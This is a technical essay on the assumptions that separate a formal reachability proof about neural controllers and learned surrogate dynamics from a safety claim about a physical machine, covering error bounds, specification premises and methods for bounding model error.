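# From a proof about a neural surrogate to a safety claim about the physical system: the assumptions in between

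## What a proof about a neural surrogate says, and what a safety claim says

In control engineering, the plant is the physical system to be controlled, such as a car, an aircraft or a robot arm. The controller is the software that reads measurements of the plant and sends back commands. Together they form the closed loop. Increasingly, the controller is a neural network. Nobody can tell from a network's weights how the loop will behave, so a research field is devoted to proving by computation that such loops stay out of dangerous states.

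The field runs a yearly friendly competition for its tools, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's 12 benchmark problems. In the adaptive cruise control problem, one car follows another, and a small network chooses the rear car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The lead car suddenly slows down, and a tool has to show that the gap stays above a safe distance for the next five seconds, for every combination of starting positions and speeds within stated ranges. The plant is a few differential equations, and only the controller is a network.

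Some researchers also replace the plant with a network, called a surrogate. They train it to predict the plant's next state, or the state's rate of change, from the current state and command. A proof about the controller and surrogate together is a proof about two networks. Whether it also implies anything about the car depends on many assumptions that the proof does not cover.

### Pushing a set of states through the loop

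In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write the whole control loop as one function. If the controller computes the command u = π(x) from the state x, and the next state is f(x, u), then one step of the loop is g(x) = f(x, π(x)). A simulation runs g from one starting point at a time. Reachability analysis starts from a whole set of points and aims to find the reachable set, which is every state the loop can enter from those points within a given time. Computing this set exactly is usually infeasible, so tools compute an over-approximation, which is a simpler set, often a box, that is guaranteed to contain the true one and is usually larger.

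In a toy example, a cart moves along a track, and its only state is its position x, in metres. The controller has one neuron, u = ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z for positive z and 0 otherwise. It pushes the cart forward when x is below 1 and otherwise does nothing. The surrogate also has one neuron and predicts the next position as ReLU(x + 0.5u). The cart starts between 0 and 2, and positions above 2.2 are unsafe.

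The crudest method, interval arithmetic, computes bounds one operation at a time. If x lies in [0, 2], then 1 − x lies in [−1, 1], u lies in [0, 1], and x + 0.5u lies in [0, 2.5]. The surrogate's ReLU leaves this last interval unchanged because it contains no negative values. The interval overlaps the unsafe region, so the method can't prove that the loop is safe, even though it is. Interval arithmetic doesn't track how u depends on x, so it gets the bound of 2.5 by pairing x = 2 with u = 1, although the controller outputs 1 only when x = 0.

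Linear bounds preserve the link between u and x. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) lies on or below the line 0.5z + 0.5 and on or above the line z. With z = 1 − x, this gives u ≤ 1 − 0.5x and u ≥ 1 − x. The next position is therefore at most 0.75x + 0.5, which reaches 2 at x = 2, and at least 0.5x + 0.5, which is 0.5 at x = 0. The new box is [0.5, 2], which is outside the unsafe region and, in this small example, exact. To cover later steps, the tool repeats the calculation from the new box. With linear bounds the upper end never exceeds 2, while with plain intervals it grows by half a metre per step and reaches 7 metres after ten steps. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe substitutes bounds in this way backwards through networks of many layers. Where the bounds are still too loose, it splits the starting box and tries again on the pieces.

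Suppose the real cart rolls 0.3 metres further than the surrogate predicts. Starting from 2, it ends up at 2.3, which is unsafe, even though the calculation above is still correct.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) gives a sufficient condition for safety: if no over-approximated set meets the unsafe states, the loop avoids them. If some set does meet them, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may exist only because the bounds are loose. In practice, none of the six tools in the paper's comparison produced a proof for two of the eight benchmark problems whose specifications hold, a quadrotor and a spacecraft docking. These methods offer soundness, which means that a tool reports "verified" only when the property holds for the mathematical object it received.

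### Why anyone verifies against a learned model

Some plants have no usable equations. Contact is a common reason, as when a robot pushes an object across a table, and cameras are another. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, point out that no formula maps a vehicle's physical state to the image its camera will record, so they train a network to generate the image and verify the loop with that network in place of the camera. They keep the equations of motion. They also write the surrogate's state as ŝ to distinguish it from the real state s, a convention worth adopting.

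In other cases the equations exist but take too much computation to analyse. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023) describes replacing them with a simpler network that has a certified upper bound on its error against the original equations. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) develops a way to certify such a bound with less computation, and states that for practical use, results "must reliably transfer to the original system". This is a much stronger position than having a surrogate alone. But the original system here is the set of equations, which is itself a model of the machine, so the certificate does not bound the error between the equations and the machine.

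Researchers also use learned dynamics simply to show that a method can handle them. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) trains a network on transitions generated from existing quadcopter equations. Verification averaged about 60 seconds with the network and 123 seconds with the equations, but one case used 25 starting partitions and the other used 4, so the times don't cleanly show which takes less computation.

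When networks stand in for both the plant and the controller, ordinary words such as "exact" can change meaning. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) approximates the plant with one recurrent network and the controller with another, then defines the "exact" forward reachable set of the pair. The set is exact with respect to the two networks, and its definition does not account for how much the first network differs from the plant.

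### DiffReach

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents DiffReach, a system that computes reachable sets fast enough for a robot to use while it plans. The dynamics, the controller, or both can be neural networks.

DiffReach represents a set of states as a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds everything the polynomial leaves out. It keeps the polynomial simple, mostly linear, so that a graphics processor can handle many sets at once. For the networks it uses CROWN, which bounds the network's output between two linear functions, much as in the cart example. Shen and Chou force these two functions to have the same slope, so together they form a linear function plus an interval. This is again a Taylor model, so the next stage can use it directly. Earlier tools typically converted to plain intervals at this step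 and lost information about how the variables depended on each other.

For a continuous-time loop, DiffReach starts each control interval by bounding the commands that the controller network can produce over the current set of states. It then holds the command constant until the next control update (a zero-order hold) and carries the set forward through the dynamics in much smaller time steps. Within each small step, it tries an interval for the accumulated error, repeats the integration with that interval included, and accepts the interval if the result falls inside it. Otherwise it enlarges the interval and tries again. For planning, where a discrete-time network predicts one step ahead, applying the linear bounds once per step is enough.

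In one speed test, Shen and Chou ran DiffReach on a dynamics network with randomly initialised weights and found it about 100 times faster than a standard CROWN implementation, with reachable sets of similar size. The network did not model any machine, but the computed sets were still sound, because soundness concerns the network that the tool received.

The largest experiment has 72 state dimensions and covers six quadrotors with spring-like coupling to the centre of the swarm, over 100 steps of 0.02 seconds. The computed set took about 0.2 seconds to compute and was on average 1.37 times as wide in the position dimensions as a set estimated from 100,000 samples. Shen and Chou do not state that the swarm's dynamics were a neural network, so this result does not show that a 72-dimensional neural surrogate was verified. Long horizons remain hard. When they extended a single-quadrotor test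 with a neural controller to five times its original length, 42% of the runs ended in sets of infinite volume, which are correct over-approximations but exclude nothing. Splitting the starting sets reduced that share to 24%.

The task closest to a physical safety question is pushing a T-shaped block to a goal pose while keeping it out of a forbidden region. The planner uses a neural model of the dynamics. It proposes sequences of pushes, computes a reachable set for each, and penalizes any sequence whose set violates the constraints. The penalty doesn't rule those sequences out, so a chosen plan counts as proved safe only if its violation term is zero. Shen and Chou also ran the planner on a Kuka iiwa robot arm, replanning about ten times a second, and they call this hardware evaluation "qualitative". They trained the block-pushing networks on data from Pymunk, a physics simulator. The proof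 therefore applies to a network that approximates the simulator, which in turn approximates the real block, table and pusher.

They write, "Guarantees are with respect to the learned dynamics", and add that a user could widen the reachable sets by calibrated bounds on the model's error. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), which verifies loops with a learned camera, also lists "Our guarantees hold for the surrogate system" among its limitations, and adds that no formal guarantee connects the surrogate with the camera it replaces.

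### The theorem and the claim

For a plan that passes the check, the theorem about the block-pushing loop comes to roughly this:

> If the surrogate starts from any *state* in the starting box and follows the planned *commands*, it stays inside the computed sets at every *step* up to the horizon, and none of these sets overlaps the *unsafe set*.

A safety engineer signs something else. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry, which comes from Defence Standard 00-56, asks for an argument that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". For the arm, such a claim might run:

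> This arm, under the *commands* of its installed controller, keeps this block, on this table, out of any *unsafe* condition at every *step* of the task, from every *state* in which an operator may start the arm.

The sentences share most of their nouns, and hardly any of the nouns keeps its meaning.

In the theorem, a state is five numbers that give the block's position and orientation and the pusher's position. The physical state also includes the friction under the block, the angles of the arm's joints, wear on the pusher tip, and whatever else affects what happens next. The meaning of "state" can vary even within one paper. Shen and Chou's planning network for the quadrotor has a state of three position coordinates, while their equations for the same aircraft have twelve state variables. They also use the starting box, which surrounds an estimate of where things are, to represent sensing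 errors, modelling errors and outside disturbances together. But a box around the starting state doesn't account for new prediction errors at every step.

In the theorem, a command is a pair of numbers giving the velocity of a cylinder in the plane. On the arm, motors have to carry out that command, and the cylinder matches the requested velocity only as closely as the joints can follow it. Software may also convert the network's output before it becomes a command. One of the competition benchmarks that Sasaki and colleagues describe comes with three controllers for the same plant. For the first, the command is the network's output minus 10, and for the other two it is the output times 11. The benchmark specifies these conversions, but on a deployed machine somebody has to check that the code applies the same ones.

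"Step" is the most ambiguous of the four terms. DiffReach has a planning step, a shorter control interval, and a still shorter integration step, and none of them is the time that a real computer takes to respond. The choice of step affects verdicts. In the previous year's competition, one tool, immrax, treated the controller as reacting continuously, while the others updated it at fixed intervals. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, trace disparities on two of the 12 benchmarks to this difference, even though all the tools used the same equations and networks. The horizon matters too, because DiffReach's planner executes the first few actions of a plan and then replans. A run of the arm is therefore a series of short calculations, each with its own starting box, and the theorem covers only one of them.

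In the theorem, the unsafe set is a region in the space of those five numbers. In the cruise-control benchmark, for example, the question is whether the cars collide within five seconds, and the formula requires the gap to stay above 10 metres plus the distance travelled in 1.4 seconds, or 52 metres at 30 metres per second. This is far stricter than avoiding a collision, which is good, but the scenario also fixes how hard the lead car brakes and leaves out a third car that cuts in. *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) gives the car industry's usual definition of safety as "absence of unreasonable risk" and argues that acceptable safety takes more than that. Both standards concern harm to people, so somebody has to judge whether the region in the model contains every way in which harm can arise.

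Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, formalize the relation between the theorem and the safety claim. An abstract guarantee is a property of a model, together with the data and other artefacts that went into it. An operational guarantee is a property of a real system in a real environment. An assumption is a falsifiable statement about both the model and the real system. In their framework, if the model has the abstract guarantee and the assumptions hold for this pairing of model and machine, then the machine has the operational guarantee. DiffReach and similar tools establish the first condition. The second consists of separate premises about the fit of the model, the sensors, the motors, the timing, the software (including its rounding errors), and the slow changes that come with use. If any of these premises is false, the safety claim no longer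 follows, even though the theorem is still true.

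## The argument written out, premise by premise

Let x be the plant's state at the start of a control period, and u the command that its motors apply during that period. Write f(x, u) for the state in which the real plant then ends up. For most machines nobody has an exact formula for f. The surrogate's prediction of the same state is N(x, u), and the controller π turns a measured state into a command. To get from the surrogate to the machine, an engineer needs bounds on three errors:

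- The model error is f(x, u) − N(x, u). Its size is at most e for every state and command in some region D.
- The sensor error is the difference between the state that the controller reads and the true state. Its size is at most s.
- The actuator error is the difference between the command that the motors apply and the one that the controller computed. Its size is at most a.

If friction or wind also affects the next state, f is a family of functions, and e has to cover all of them.

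### The inclusion theorem

A tool that verifies the bare surrogate pushes sets through N(x, π(x)). For a result about the machine, it has to let all three errors take any allowed value in every period. It begins with a set R₀ that contains every permitted starting state. From each set Rₖ it computes a next set Rₖ₊₁ that contains

N(x, π(x + v) + w) + d

for every x in Rₖ and every v, w and d no larger than s, a and e respectively.

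Suppose that, at every step k before the horizon, D contains each state in Rₖ paired with each command the loop could apply there. Then the plant's state xₖ at the k-th sample lies in Rₖ for every k up to the horizon. If no Rₖ intersects the unsafe set, the plant is not in an unsafe state at any of these samples.

The proof is by induction. The starting state x₀ lies in R₀, because R₀ contains every permitted start. Suppose that xₖ lies in Rₖ. The controller reads xₖ + v, for some v no larger than s, and the motors apply u = π(xₖ + v) + w, for some w no larger than a. The plant moves to f(xₖ, u). Let d = f(xₖ, u) − N(xₖ, u). Since D contains xₖ and u, d is no larger than e. The new state is therefore N(xₖ, π(xₖ + v) + w) + d, and Rₖ₊₁ contains every point of that form.

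*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* covers the part of this argument that concerns d. It shows that, within the region, every trajectory of the original equations is also a trajectory of the network plus a disturbance no larger than the certified error. The certificate requires the equations, or at least linear functions that bound them, so someone who has only the machine has to measure e instead.

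### When the sets leave the region

The cart from the toy example starts between 0 and 2 metres, and positions above 2.2 are unsafe. Suppose its sensor and motor are perfect, engineers have tested it only between 0 and 2.1, and within that range it never ends a step more than 0.05 metres from the surrogate's prediction. The controller does nothing past 1 metre, so the errors add up at the far end. The upper ends of the successive sets are 2, 2.05, 2.10, 2.15 and 2.20.

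None of these sets contains an unsafe position, but the theorem covers only three steps. To compute the set for the fourth step, the tool used the error bound at positions between 2.10 and 2.15, where nobody has tested the cart and the track may slope downhill.

It would be circular to argue that the bound always applies because the plant stays inside the region, since the calculation showing that it stays inside uses the bound. A plant that leaves the region and violates the bound there is consistent with both "if the bound holds, the plant stays inside" and "if the plant stays inside, the bound holds", so these two statements don't prove that the plant stays inside. The induction avoids the circle by showing that xₖ is in Rₖ before using the bound at xₖ, and a tool can check that D contains Rₖ by comparing the two sets.

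Research on learned models often assumes this condition. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the error on a set assumed to contain the states and actions the rollouts visit. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) assumes a bound "on the rollout region". This assumption is acceptable in a lemma meant to explain why long predictions drift, but a safety claim requires showing that the condition holds.

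### Adding the error bound afterwards

Many published proofs, including DiffReach's, concern the surrogate alone. If somebody measures e later, these proofs may still be useful, depending on how fast errors grow.

The closed loop has Lipschitz constant L if two states a distance δ apart are never more than Lδ apart one period later. Start the plant and the surrogate together. In each period the existing gap grows by a factor of at most L, and the model adds a new error of at most e. After k periods the gap is at most e(1 + L + … + L^(k−1)), which equals

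e(L^k − 1)/(L − 1)

when L is not 1, and ke when it is. With e = 0.01 and k = 50, the bound is about 0.1 for L = 0.9, 0.5 for L = 1, and about 11.6 for L = 1.1. Below 1, old errors fade and the gap never exceeds e/(1 − L). Above 1, it can grow exponentially.

The values 0.9 and 1.1 can belong to the same machine. Suppose the plant's next state is 1.1x + u and the controller's command is u = −0.2x. The plant alone has L = 1.1, while the plant and controller together have L = 0.9. Published versions of the bound usually fix the commands in advance, as *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* does, so they use the constant for the plant alone. Including feedback can give a much smaller bound, but only if the constant is computed for the whole loop. Bounding the plant and controller separately ignores the minus sign and gives 1.1 + 0.2 = 1.3, which raises the bound on the gap after 50 steps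 to about 16,600.

The premises also depend on whether L describes the surrogate or the machine. *ATLAS* (2026) uses the constant of the learned predictor, so the error bound must hold along the true trajectory. A tool can compute this constant from the network, but D must contain the bare sets widened by the gap, since the real machine's state may be anywhere in those widened sets. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) uses the constant of the true dynamics and needs the error bound only at the predicted states, which the bare proof has already located. But someone must then also establish L for the machine. The paper treats its own measured value as a practical monitor, "rather than a certified global constant".

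If the bare sets clear the unsafe set by more than the gap at every step, the plant is safe too (at the samples, and with perfect sensors and motors). The cart has 0.2 metres of clearance and L = 1, so an error of 0.05 metres per step uses up the clearance in four steps. A bare proof is therefore very useful for a loop that contracts and has a generous margin, but of very little use for an unstable loop over a long horizon. Including the errors in the loop from the start usually gives tighter sets than adding the gap afterwards, because L is a single worst case over all states and directions.

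All of this also applies outside safety work. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves a version of the result for models that predict probability distributions, and cites Lorenz's 1972 work for an early observation of the effect.

### Seven premises

The theorem is about samples, sets and bounds. A claim about a physical machine needs all of the following.

1. Specification: the unsafe set, the starting set and the operating domain capture the physical danger. People can only judge this.
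2. Model: throughout D, the plant's next state lies within e of the surrogate's prediction. Engineers can measure the error at the points they test. They can prove a bound for all points only relative to equations, or to some assumption about how the error varies between tests.
3. Sensing: whenever the controller acts, its reading lies within s of the true state. Engineers measure this against a better instrument.
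4. Actuation: the command that the motors apply lies within a of the computed one. This too is a matter for measurement.
5. Timing: commands take effect at the times the model assumes, and nothing dangerous happens between samples. Part of this is open to proof, given a limit on how fast the plant can move. The computer's real delays mostly need measuring.
6. Computation: the computed sets contain what they should, rounding errors included, they stay inside D, and the deployed controller computes the same function as the one in the proof. This is the premise that mathematics can come closest to settling, although in practice people prove some of it and test the rest.
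7. Persistence: the deployed plant and software remain those that engineers assessed. Comparing files settles the matter for the software. Wear needs repeated measurement, and whether anything else will change before the next inspection is a judgment.

A measurement describes only the past, so "measured" is a weaker claim than it sounds. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* gives a reason to be especially careful in control. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound future ones, requires the test data and the operating data to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability. Data from feedback loops often violate this condition, for instance when a new controller takes the plant to states that the old one seldom visited.

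Premises 2, 3, 4 and 6 have a close precedent in software engineer David Parnas's four-variable model. Parnas and Madey (1995), in *Functional documents for computer systems*, distinguish monitored quantities in the world, values in the computer's input registers, values in its output registers, and controlled quantities in the world. Sensing links monitored quantities to inputs, the software links inputs to outputs, and actuation links outputs to controlled quantities. A further relation, NAT (for nature), records which combinations of monitored and controlled quantities the environment allows. A surrogate stands in for NAT. Parnas and Madey write every quantity as a function of continuous time, so their description includes what happens between samples, which the theorem above doesn't cover.

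*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) gives a more recent formalization, in which the argument can fail at fewer points. It writes an assumption as a restriction on starting states, dynamics functions and measurement functions. The real and modelled systems have the same controller by definition, so half of premise 6 is automatically true. The paper also describes a trade-off that applies to e, s and a. Larger allowances make the assumptions more likely to hold, but they make the proof harder to obtain. If the paper's system had been verified only for zero measurement noise, a monitor would have rejected that assumption almost all the time on a real system.

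### The specification premise

Premise 1 is the only one that can't be reduced to a number. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out its logic for software in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997), and a University of Waterloo course page, *Terminology*, reproduces their definitions. A requirement describes the environment as the customer wants the machine to make it. A domain assumption describes the environment as it is without the machine, or in spite of it. A specification is also a wish, but one that a programmer can implement directly. Slides by Daniel Jackson at MIT connect the three with the check A ∧ S ⇒ R, which means that the domain assumptions and the specification together must imply the requirement. If they don't, the designer can fix the design, rely on more assumptions, or settle for a smaller goal.

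For the block-pushing arm, the requirement is that nobody gets hurt and nothing valuable breaks. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) places requirements in the environment, but the unsafe set in a surrogate proof is defined in the surrogate's variables. Somebody has to translate the requirement into those variables, and premise 1 amounts to the claim that the translation leaves out nothing important.

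The unsafe set can't include hazards that the surrogate has no variables to describe. The block-pushing network's five numbers describe only the block and the pusher, so no region of their space, however large, represents the arm's elbow hitting the operator.

A failure of the starting-set assumption can be harder to notice. Those five numbers include no velocities, so a block still sliding from the last push has the same state as a block at rest in the same position. If an operator restarts the task too early, the five numbers may fall inside the starting box while the block is still moving, which the proof doesn't cover.

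The operating domain covers every other condition that must hold, such as there being only one block, a dry table and no hand in the workspace. A condition of this kind failed on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles because the rising moon was reflecting its radar. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argues that there is no reason to think the designers would have considered the moon even if they had written a formal specification and proved that the program met it.

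Smith's other example is a contract that requires a refrigerator to keep its interior between 3 and 6 degrees, use at most 200 watts, and hold half a cubic metre. The contract doesn't forbid the refrigerator from flinging projectiles when somebody opens the door. It is also too strict, since a customer could put a running toaster inside and complain about the temperature. A proper contract has to describe how people will use the refrigerator as well as the refrigerator itself.

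Specifications can also have trivial solutions. Smith imagines a program that must find A and B such that A × B = C, and that provably succeeds by always answering 1 and C. Similarly, a robot arm can keep a block out of a forbidden region by never moving. Akinwande and colleagues assess trajectories against a goal set as well as an unsafe set, and the goal set excludes that solution.

Safety engineers use hazard analysis to look for missing dangers, which helps but doesn't prove premise 1. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, considers the usual argument that because the team searched for hazards adequately and manages every hazard it found, it manages every hazard. An accident from an unforeseen hazard would refute the conclusion. One can make the argument deductive by assuming that the team found all the hazards, but this would "merely relocate the unavoidable induction". In a surrogate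 proof, the induction moves to premise 1, which may also be where most of the danger is. In a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, the safety researcher Nancy Leveson wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

### An old dispute, and an objection

Computer scientists argued somewhat heatedly about much of this in the 1980s. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had already denied, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), that program proofs could play the role that proofs play in mathematics. Smith objected to the word "correct". A correctness proof shows that a program agrees with a specification, and people write both in terms of the same model, so he wanted to call the result "relative consistency". He thought there was no theory at all of the relation between the model and the world.

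The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988). People can prove things about algorithms because algorithms are logical structures, but a running program causes physical events, and Fetzer held that no generally applicable, completely reliable method could guarantee its performance, even in theory. Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), reports the replies. Three of the critics, Bevier, Smith (a different Smith) and Young, admitted that a physical AND gate doesn't always behave like the Boolean function, but thought the gap too small to matter. Barwise himself blamed a "Fallacy of Identification", in which people confuse a model with the thing it models. On his view, people can prove theorems about the model, and those theorems are useful to the extent that the model fits.

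McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, divided the question in what still looks like the best way. His example is a program that clears aircraft to land. One specification relates the program's inputs to its outputs, and whether the program meets it is a purely mathematical question. Another specification, that the aircraft land safely, depends on accurate sensors, working radios, obedient pilots, sound aircraft, and the absence of any aircraft not using the system. Given a theory of all these, one can try to prove that the first specification implies the second. This scheme is much like Zave and Jackson's, and the inclusion theorem is an instance of it.

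One could object that every proof about the world has assumptions and bridges stand up anyway, so neural surrogates need no special concern. McCarthy and Barwise both said that program verification has the same philosophical problems as any other applied mathematics. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, adds that Fetzer's argument works only against somebody who would give up testing altogether, which nobody sensible does. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a full proof of its functions, still test whether its interface is what people intended and how long its operations take. Those tests bear on premises 1 (specification) and 5 (timing).

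The objection is logically right, but the assumptions behind a bridge or a chip are much better than those behind a typical surrogate. Barwise thought that models of computers were "in above average shape" and that modelling the environment and the user was far harder. A surrogate is a model of the environment. People have tested Newton's laws for three centuries, in circumstances no single project could reproduce, whereas a surrogate is fitted to one data set. An engineer can also see that an equation of motion has no friction term, but would find it very hard to spot the same omission in a matrix of weights.

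*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent that plans inside a flawed model may exploit the model's errors, a problem that bridges don't have. DiffReach's planner, for example, searches for pushes whose predicted sets avoid the forbidden region. If the network wrongly predicts that the block will stop short after some hard push, the search will tend to favour that push. An average error over randomly chosen pushes doesn't cover this case, because the planner doesn't choose at random, but a bound that truly holds throughout D does, because it covers every push.

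## Does the learned model bound the plant?

Premise 2 requires a number e such that, for every state and command in D, the plant's next state lies within e of the surrogate's prediction. Nobody can test every state and command, so the tests must be combined with something else, which may be a set of equations, a generous allowance for disturbances, a limit on how sharply the error can vary, or a reason to think that future runs will resemble past ones. Researchers have built methods on all four, but only the theorems that start from equations or from a limit on the error's variation have the form of premise 2.

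### Certifying the network against equations

Suppose engineers have equations f for the plant and train a network N to replace them. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* proves statements of the form

|f(x) − N(x)| ≤ ε for every x in a bounded region,

where x includes any commands and the size of a vector is its largest component.

The proof is a search for a point that violates the inequality. Network verifiers generally can't handle square roots and sines, but they handle linear functions well. The program therefore divides the region into boxes and replaces f in each box with its tangent at the centre (a first-order Taylor expansion), plus an interval that contains the difference between f and the tangent everywhere in the box. It then uses Marabou, a network verifier, to check whether any point in the box could have an error above ε, given that interval. If there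 is no such point, the box passes. If Marabou returns a point, the program computes the true error there. If that error is above ε, the point is a counterexample. Otherwise, the tangent was too crude, so the program cuts the box in half and tries again.

One of the paper's plants is a water tank whose level x changes at the rate 1.5 − √x, for levels between 0.1 and 10. The square root curves sharply near zero, so a tangent stays within the tolerance of 0.007 only on a box about 0.1 wide at the bottom of the range, compared with about 2.3 at the top. The program needs small boxes only at low levels, and it certified a network with three layers of 64 neurons in 0.56 seconds. An older approach, which gives the nonlinear formula directly to a solver called dReal, took 459 seconds. Across ten plants, the new method certified every network of this size, including one for a spacecraft with five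 state variables and two inputs, while dReal ran past its one-hour limit on eight.

Another experiment shows that some errors can exceed the tolerance even when the average error is low. The network predicted 50 future states of a two-variable system. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, or a typical error of about 0.045, and the tolerance was 0.1. The program certified 99.03% of the region but found two starting points with errors above 0.1. Both lay near a corner, where training data are often sparse. An engineer could remove the uncertified boxes from D and then check that the reachable sets stay out of them.

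The new premise is that the equations describe the machine. If the machine's next state is always within e′ of the one the equations give, and the network's is always within ε of it, then the machine's and the network's next states differ by at most e = e′ + ε. For a differential equation, ε bounds the error in the rate of change, so it first has to be converted into a bound on the error in the next state. In the tank, a rate error of 0.007 per second over a control period of 0.1 seconds changes the level by at most about 0.0007, and a sticky valve could easily change it by more.

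The program needs only linear bounds on f, so f need not describe anything physical. In one test, f was a 4.2-million-parameter network trained on trajectories of the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos. The program took 89 hours to check a 67,000-parameter network against it at a tolerance of 0.6.

### Enlarging the disturbances until the recordings fit

People who lack trustworthy equations for a machine can work from recordings of its behavior. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, use a property called reachset conformance. They test the robot repeatedly, each time from a known starting state and with known inputs. For each test, they compute the set of outputs the model allows at each moment. The model is reachset conformant if every measured output lies in the set for the moment it was measured.

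One method starts with a linear model and adds two sets of unknown disturbances, W acting on the state and V on the measurement. It then subtracts the model's disturbance-free prediction from each recording. Because the model is linear, the remainders from all the tests must fit into the same sequence of sets, whose sizes depend linearly on the sizes of W and V. A linear program can then find the smallest W and V for which these sets enclose every remainder. This doesn't work for a neural surrogate, which isn't linear. But if engineers can measure the surrogate's whole state, they can simply set e to the largest one-step error in the recordings.

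The paper reports 497,880 test cases for each joint of a six-joint robot arm. It counts every sample, taken 4 milliseconds apart, as the start of a new test. The tests therefore overlap almost completely, and the evidence amounts to 33 minutes of motion.

Liu and colleagues fitted six models to these data. The simplest treats a joint as a mass that responds at once. The most detailed adds a delay of one sample in each direction and the software that estimates velocity. For the first joint, the acceleration that had to be attributed to disturbances fell from 2.2 with the simplest model to 0.76 with the most detailed. The fitting procedure guarantees that all six models enclose every recording. Even a very poor model will conform if its disturbances are large enough, but its reachable sets may then be too large to prove anything.

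The arm has position sensors but no velocity sensors, so the starting velocity in each test is an estimate, and errors in that estimate end up in W and V. The fit therefore supports the model and sensing premises together, and e and s can't simply be read off from it. Conformance tests and safety proofs also need opposite kinds of approximation. A safety proof needs a set at least as large as the true one, while a strict conformance test needs one no larger, because an oversized set might enclose a measurement that the model doesn't allow. For linear models in discrete time, the sets are exact, so this problem doesn't arise.

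Contact is a harder case, since the force on a robot can jump from zero to hundreds of newtons when the robot hits something. Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, had a small robot strike a wooden board. Their model has one linear mode for free motion and another for contact, each with its own disturbances, and a further disturbance at the moment of impact. They fitted it to ten recordings, five at 0.1 metres per second and five at 0.2. The fitted model enclosed all fifteen held-out recordings, which were made at three speeds between those two.

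The model failed at 0.25 metres per second, which is above the robot's normal working range. The impact tilted the robot's mounting, which had not happened in any of the ten recordings. Adding one recording at this speed repaired the model, which then also enclosed the recordings at 0.225 metres per second, but it also raised the fitted scale of the error in measured contact force from 153.5 to 239.6. Tang and Althoff's example of a safety threshold is a contact force of 300 newtons. They also added one recording from a second, larger robot to the original ten. The new model enclosed most of that robot's behaviour, but some positions fell outside by less than 0.0002 metres for a twentieth of a second. Tang and Althoff suggest adding more tests or widening the set by hand.

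They describe reachset conformance as "necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties". This is right if the model has to enclose everything the robot could do, but recordings show only what it has done. A single measurement outside the set refutes conformance, while no finite number of measurements inside the set can establish it. The fifteen recordings at intermediate speeds are better evidence than the ten used for fitting, which were bound to fit. But even if those fifteen were a random sample of future use, which is a generous assumption, fifteen successes out of fifteen would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 18% at the 95% confidence level.

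This method assumes that the recordings contain disturbances as bad as any the machine will meet, or that the engineers have added enough margin to make up the difference. The choice of tests matters more here than their number. One hard impact revealed the tilting mount, which half a million overlapping tests of gentle motion would not have done.

### From samples to every point

If the model's error can't change quickly from place to place, tests at closely spaced points bound the error everywhere in between. Suppose engineers test the cart every 10 centimetres and never find an error above 0.05 metres, and they know that the error changes by at most 0.2 metres per metre of track. Every position is within 5 centimetres of a tested one, so the error can't exceed 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.06 metres anywhere.

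Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, apply this idea to the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator. They choose sample states so that every state lies within a distance r of one, and sample commands so that every command lies within q of one. They run both models from every combination and train a small network γ to be at least as large as the gap at each sample. Their theorem says that for every state x and command u in the region, the gap in each coordinate is at most

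γ(x, u) + L₁√(r² + q²) + L₂r + L₃q.

L₁ limits how fast γ varies, while L₂ and L₃ limit how fast the gap varies with the state and with the command. The proof relates each untested point to its nearest sample, where the gap is no larger than γ. Between the two points, the gap changes by at most L₂r + L₃q, and γ changes by at most L₁√(r² + q²).

One case study is a wheeled robot that can move in any direction, simulated in Gazebo. A controller designed for the simple model alone drove the robot into an obstacle, while one designed with the gap function reached its target safely. A simulated pendulum gave a similar result. Such bounds can be loose, however. For the wheeled robot, the learned gap was at most 0.11 along one axis and 0.08 along the other. With r = 0.01, q = 0.014, L₁ = 10, and L₂ and L₃ close to 1, the extra terms add about 0.2. The robot moves at most 0.3 along each axis in a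 control period, so the guaranteed error is nearly as large as the largest possible movement. Most of the addition comes from L₁, which is a design choice, so a smoother γ would tighten the bound.

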